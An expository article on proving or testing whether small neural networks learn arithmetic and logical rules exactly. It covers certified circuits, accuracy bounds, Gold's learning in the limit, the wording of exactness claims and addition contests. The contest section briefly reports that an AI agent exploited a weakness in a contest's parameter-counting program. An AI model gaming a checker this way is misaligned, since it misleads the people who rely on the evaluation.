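Some recent proofs apply to the trained network directly. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) trained small circuits to recognize relations, such as who is whose uncle in a family tree or which points of a graph are at most six edges apart. The correct rule is again known in advance, as a logical formula. They prove in two stages that a circuit follows this rule on every finite graph in the task's domain, whatever its size.

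First, a program calculates guaranteed limits on the circuit's output for each logical situation. In the circuit for "has a father", the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for a person without a father in the data, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for a person with one. A negative output means "no", so the circuit computes exactly the formula "there is someone who is this person's father". The limits hold for all inputs, so the proof, unlike metric extraction, does not depend on a sample of runs.

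The program then compares this formula with the correct one. For most formulas the method allows, if two of them differ on any graph, they also differ on a small graph that contains only the objects one of the formulas refers to. For these formulas, the program therefore only needs to check graphs up to that size. Some proved circuits use a different formula from the target. For example, the first successful circuit for "at most six edges" looks for a path of up to two edges followed by one of up to four, while the target formula has the longer part first.

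Out of 140 training attempts on 14 tasks, 96 ended with a proof. Another 12 circuits made no errors on the validation and test data but remained unproved. Two of these were wrong. They were supposed to recognize points with exactly one or exactly two outgoing edges, but they also required some point in the graph to be a color other than red. A graph with only red points exposed this error, which the test data had missed. A third circuit was correct, but the program could not prove it until the researchers removed a redundant part of its formula.

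Each extraction had to finish within 30 minutes and use at most 6 gigabytes of memory. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they do not cover rounding on a graphics processor. The 2017 proofs are stronger in this respect because Cai and colleagues checked the actual network's outputs for every case.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, use the training error as a certificate. Their reference is the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point in a graph. At each step, it replaces a point's distance with the smallest sum of a neighbor's distance and the length of the edge between them. The network also takes a minimum over neighbors, so training only has to find the right parameters.

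In the simplest example, the network has five parameters and the training set consists of eight graphs with one or two edges each. If every output on these graphs is within 0.0005 of the right value, then one step of the network is accurate to within 1% plus 0.01 on a graph of any size. Many choices of the five parameters give the same output, but the error on the eight graphs can be small only if three combinations of the parameters are close to the values that reproduce a Bellman-Ford step.

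For larger networks, Nerem and colleagues add a penalty for every nonzero parameter. They calculate the fewest nonzero parameters a network needs for the task, which gives the lowest possible value of the training objective. A network whose objective is close to this value has a small relative error on every graph, and one that reaches it is exact. A small relative error is often acceptable for distances, but when a model adds numbers, a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

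Certifying a network from a few examples depends on tightly limiting the set of networks it could be. According to *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026), some functions need only a polynomial number of labeled examples to single them out among transformers of a given size. If the transformers can have one more attention head and slightly more width, the same functions can require exponentially many examples.

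### Accuracy bounds and the problem of scale

Other researchers prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy rather than proving that it is exact. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can try all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average.

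They then looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks work. The transformers give a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copy the number that gets the most. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses these facts only has to examine sequences with at most three different numbers and assume the worst case elsewhere. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than the earlier proof, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95%. A still shorter proof, with 2²¹ operations, guarantees only 70%.

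The guarantees weaken because every network also contains small irregular terms that nobody can explain. A proof has to assume that these terms combine as badly as possible, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key challenge for larger models. Later work extended such proofs to modular addition and related operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), another bottleneck is that researchers have so far had to write these proofs by hand.

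The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to explain the accuracy of even smaller networks from their weights alone. Its *AlgZoo* contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. A short calculation shows that a ten-parameter network for lists of two numbers errs on about one in 13,000 inputs. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters and still can't estimate its accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does.

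By comparison, the DFST for binary addition has 891 parameters and the one for decimal multiplication has 162,108. The controllers extracted from such networks could be proved exact because the proofs deal only with a table of at most a few hundred states, not with the weights. The training traces also help because they specify every intermediate step. ARC studies networks that learned only from inputs and answers and could solve the task in any way that worked, and it wants to explain the weights themselves.

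Similar extraction methods exist for small transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates them into programs in a language related to C-RASP. The translation is exact if layer normalization, one step of the transformer's calculation, can be treated as linear. The method often produces short, readable programs, but it does not succeed for transformers that fail on longer inputs. An exact translation shows only that the program matches the network, so someone still has to prove the program correct.

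Other certificates cover only some inputs. *BlockCert* (2025) extracts blocks of a transformer, using activations recorded on a set of prompts, and attaches certificates that a simple program can check. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements about a transformer's attention that hold for a limited range of changes to one input. *TorchLean* (2026) formalizes neural networks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that the compact proofs and a method for finding circuits with proven guarantees still work only on small models, because such proofs are hard to scale to modern transformers.

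## How claims of exact learning are qualified

Researchers who call a network exact may mean that it scored perfectly on a test, or that a proof shows it is correct on every input. One of the oldest claims of exact learning is only that a learner will eventually settle on the right rule, whether or not anyone can tell when it has.

### Eventually right

In 1967, E. M. Gold defined identification in the limit. A learner receives an endless series of examples and names a rule after each one. It identifies the true rule in the limit if, from some point on, it always names that rule. It need not announce that it has reached this point, and often it can't. For example, suppose the learner has to identify a finite set of words from a list in which every word of the set eventually appears. If it always guesses "exactly the words seen so far", it is right once the last new word has appeared. But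 another new word could always follow, so the learner never knows that its guess is final. The lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit* compare this to science, where scientists never receive confirmation that a hypothesis is correct.

Even this is too much to ask of a learner that sees only input-output pairs and must be able to identify every computable function. For any such learner, we can construct a function *f* that defeats it, one value at a time:

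1. Look for a number of further zeros after which the learner names a program that predicts another 0. The named programs may run forever, so we try all numbers of zeros side by side.
2. Give *f* these zeros as its next values, followed by a 1, so that the prediction is wrong.
3. Return to step 1.

Step 1 always ends, because a function that stays at 0 from here on is computable, so the learner would have to identify it. The procedure computes *f*, so *f* is also computable, yet the learner guesses wrong infinitely often. Gold also proved that this impossibility holds even if the learner chooses the inputs.

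A learner that goes through all machines in order may never finish checking a candidate against an input-output pair, because the candidate may run forever and the learner cannot tell whether it is just slow. With a trace, the check always finishes, because the learner runs the candidate only for as many steps as the trace has.

Papazov and colleagues write that traces "enable exact identification of any computable function in the limit". This result applies to a learner that tries every machine, and it does not show what gradient descent has found after 25 traces. They also note that Gold's barrier does not rule out learning a particular arithmetic algorithm from input-output pairs. For example, a "learner" that ignores its data and always names the schoolbook adder succeeds at addition immediately.

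### Why aim for exactness

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argued that developers should make exactness their goal for any learned system that has to reason deductively. Ordinary training tries to make a model's average error small. With ℓ(x) for the model's error on input *x*, the two goals are

statistical learning: make the average of ℓ(x) small, for *x* drawn from the training distribution

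exact learning: make the largest ℓ(x) small, over all valid *x*

György and colleagues begin their argument by observing that a well-formed sum or logic puzzle has a definite correct answer. The developer of a general-purpose system does not know which inputs people will give it, so must prepare for every possible distribution. Some distributions assign all the probability to a single input, so a system that does well on every distribution must do well on every input. Exactness also spares developers from deciding which errors are acceptable, and György and colleagues consider even unlikely errors unacceptable where one could be catastrophic.

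A learner can predict almost perfectly without identifying the exact rule. In one example, a learner sees random pairs of 20-digit binary numbers and must determine whether the rule is "the left number is larger" or "the left number is at least as large". The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in a million pairs. With fewer than 524,288 random examples, any learner has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify at least one of the two rules when it is the correct one, although either rule would give the right answer for 99.9999% of pairs. For a standard type of linear classifier, 82 examples chosen well by a teacher are always enough to identify the rule.

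One objection is that larger models and better benchmarks might eventually remove all the errors that matter, and György and colleagues accept that this is possible. Another is that a symbolic program could do the reasoning, so that a failure of learning could slow the system down but never make it wrong. They reply that ordinary language would still have to be translated into symbols, and cite a learned translator that was right 76% of the time on familiar material and 46% on unfamiliar material. This reply has little force for written arithmetic, which is already symbolic.

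One objection to exact learning as a goal is that exactness is very hard to verify. A network that compares two 32-digit binary numbers would take almost 600 years to check on every possible pair, at a billion pairs per second. György and colleagues answer that a goal can be worth pursuing even when nobody can confirm that a particular network has reached it. That is reasonable for a research goal, but researchers who aim for exactness and then run tests can still report only the test results.

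### Six kinds of claim

The table lists claims about arithmetic networks, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column shows whether a single wrong answer on a valid input would refute the claim.

| Claim | Wording | Conditions | Refuted by one wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | "above 98% exact-match accuracy" | Random sums of 100-digit numbers | No |
| No error found | "could not find a single error" | Best trained networks, up to the longest inputs that fit in memory | Only if the answer was among the tests |
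| Exact with high probability | "exactly, with high probability" | Average of many infinitely wide networks, numbers of a fixed length | No, a small risk of failure is part of the claim |
| Exact extracted controller | "exactly follow the target behavior" | The small table read off the network | Yes, if the controller makes the error |
| Exact network, under assumptions | "subject to stability assumptions" | Assumptions about every valid run | No, but an assumption must be false |
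| Exact network | "provably recovers" | A complete list of cases, all checked | Yes |

Papazov and colleagues use the first wording for a 2024 result by Zhou and colleagues, who had trained a transformer on sums of up to 40 digits. The title of that work, *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization but Not Robustly*, is itself qualified. Other researchers counted anything above 95% as success. A network with a simple fault can pass such a threshold. In decimal addition, a column generates a carry with probability 45% and passes one on with probability 10%. A network that failed on every carry of four or more places would still get more than 95% of random 100-digit sums right. One that failed only on carries of five or more places would get more than 99.5% right.

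Papazov and colleagues used the second phrase in 2025 and later used the last to describe the recursive networks of Cai and colleagues. The title of their own 2025 paper began with "Exact Learning of Arithmetic", although the evidence consisted of tests. In the abstract, they wrote more carefully that they were exploring "the possibility of exact algorithmic learning".

In 2026, Papazov and colleagues used the term differently, applying "differentiable exact learning" to the whole procedure of training a network, extracting a table from it and proving the table correct. The extracted table is therefore the exact object in their "exact learning of a universal controller". They say so plainly, but someone who reads only the heading could easily think the phrase refers to the network.

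### Exact with high probability

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves the claim in the third row. Its networks carry out an algorithm one small step at a time. For addition, the input is a row of bits that holds the two numbers and the carries. The network returns what the row should be after the next step, which either adds the bits in each column or moves the carries one column to the left. A program rounds each output to 0 or 1 and feeds the row back in. Adding two *n*-bit numbers takes at most 2*n* steps.

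The training set contains one example for each local rule, such as "if both bits in column 3 are 1, leave 0 and carry 1". For ten-bit numbers there are 40 examples and 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible pairs of numbers.

In theory, a two-layer network of infinite width responds to a new row by weighting its training examples. Each example that matches part of the row raises its output bits, and each of the others lowers its output bits a little. For addition, at least four of these reductions are needed to cancel one match, and no output bit receives more than two. Averaged over all random starting weights, every output therefore falls on the correct side of zero.

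A single network can deviate from this average, so Back de Luca and colleagues train many networks independently and average their outputs before rounding. How many networks they need grows roughly with the square of the numbers' length.

"High probability" has a different meaning here than in PAC learning, where even a successful learner may be wrong on a small share of inputs. The only risk is an unlucky set of starting weights; otherwise, the averaged networks are right on every pair of numbers of the given length.

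The result requires an example of every local rule, encoded so that the examples do not overlap, and a network of infinite width, which no one can build. Back de Luca and colleagues checked the predicted average numerically for addition and multiplication, but they trained actual networks only to rearrange bits. Papazov and colleagues point out that longer numbers also require new training. A DFST, by contrast, uses the same weights for every length.

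### How to read a reported length

Claims based on tests need more detail than a single number, and the appendix to the 2026 paper supplies much of it. A score of "at least 5,000" gives the largest length tested, so a difference between two such scores may reflect only how far each model was tested. Kaiser and Sutskever tested the Neural GPU on products of 2,000-bit numbers, while Papazov and colleagues tested the DFST on binary multiplication only up to 1,000 digits, which does not show that the DFST is worse. The unit can also differ between tasks. For most tasks of the universal simulator, "at least 500" is the number of input symbols, but for two of them it is the value of a parameter that also makes the simulated program larger.

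Scores below the maximum come from the binary search described earlier, which tries only about a dozen lengths when the maximum is 5,000 digits. If the search returns 1,258, the network passed at that length but may fail at 700 digits or pass again at 3,000.

How a test counts errors also matters when the network receives the reference's readings instead of its own, as it did in the 2026 tests. Those tests required every action to match. A score that gave credit for individual actions would be misleading, because the network would continue from the reference's readings after each error. If it got five of the roughly 50 million actions in a 5,000-digit addition wrong, it would score 99.99999%, even though the first error could lead to many more if the network used its own readings.

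A report should also state whether the network ran in parallel or step by step, because the two methods can round differently. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) equals 1. The Softmax DFSTs ran step by step in their first tests, unlike the ordinary DFSTs. So did the RNNs and GRUs, even where the shared configuration file lists the parallel option, so that file alone is not a reliable record of the method used.

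Finally, a reader needs to know how many networks the researchers trained. Across the four arithmetic tasks, 15 of the 36 DFSTs passed both the random and the repeated-digit test at the maximum length, and the main results come from selected networks. All 36 used the same random seed for the data, although Papazov and colleagues say they also saw strong results with three different seeds. They present their results "without asserting success for every schedule or seed". A claim that the method produces networks that pass, rather than that one network passed, needs to account for the failures as well as the successes. Selection does not weaken a proof, however, because a certificate for one controller is valid regardless of how many attempts it took.

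### Contests with a fixed set of sums

Two contests reward the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs one, AdderBoard, which accepts both trained networks and networks with hand-set weights. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* gives the rules of the other. Both test entries on 10,000 random sums and ten edge cases, including long carries, and require 99% accuracy to pass.

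AdderBoard ranks networks that reach the pass mark by size alone. In one version of the ranking, a 95-parameter network with 99.03% accuracy is placed above a 101-parameter network with 100%. Paradigm requires 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010, so a network can qualify even if it gets all ten edge cases wrong. It could also qualify while failing on every carry of four or more places, since only about 32 of 10,000 random sums contain one.

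These tests are stricter than those for DFSTs in one respect. Paradigm runs the networks with its own program, which feeds each predicted digit back in, so a network has to continue from its own mistakes. But AdderBoard generates its sums from a public random seed, 2025, so anyone can produce the whole test in advance.

In *MicroAdder*, the programmer evindor reports a trained transformer with 57 parameters and "100% accuracy (10,010/10,010)". The count in brackets shows that the percentage refers only to the sums tested, out of 10²⁰ possible pairs of ten-digit numbers, including those with leading zeros. If the test sums played no part in making the network, 10,000 passes limit its failure rate to 0.03% at 95% confidence, which still allows about 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong answers.

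If the maker of such a network could choose its parameters with the test in view, the limit is much weaker. A network of this size could not simply store the answers. That would take about 340,000 bits, and 57 parameters of 32 bits each hold only 1,824. But we would have to allow for all 2¹⁸²⁴ possible settings, and solve

2¹⁸²⁴ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a limit of about 12% if the network's design did not depend on the test. Drawing new random sums after each submission would restore the limit of 0.03%.

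Papailiopoulos describes the hand-set networks as "a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition". They may be, but the contest only tests them on the same 10,010 sums. A proof would have to show from the weights that every digit is correct even after rounding errors. According to *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI agent designed a five-parameter network in eight minutes for $1.05. The network passed all 10,010 sums with each of three random seeds. In its next session, the agent exploited a weakness in the program that counts parameters, so the reliability of a contest result also depends on the checking program.

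### One claim rewritten

The abstract of the 2025 paper by Papazov and colleagues states that their models "generalize without error to inputs thousands of times longer than the training examples". "Without error" refers to the sums and products they tested, and "models" to the best ones they trained. "Thousands of times" is true of the traces, but even for binary addition, the longest test numbers had only about 1,280 times as many digits as the longest training numbers. For decimal multiplication, the factor was 36. An accurate version would be:

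For each of four arithmetic tasks, the best trained network made no errors on ten random pairs of numbers, five of which were at the greatest length that fit in memory. It also made no errors on any pair of repeated-digit numbers of that length. The longest test numbers had between 36 and about 1,280 times as many digits as the longest training numbers, depending on the task. These tests do not show that any of the networks is exact.
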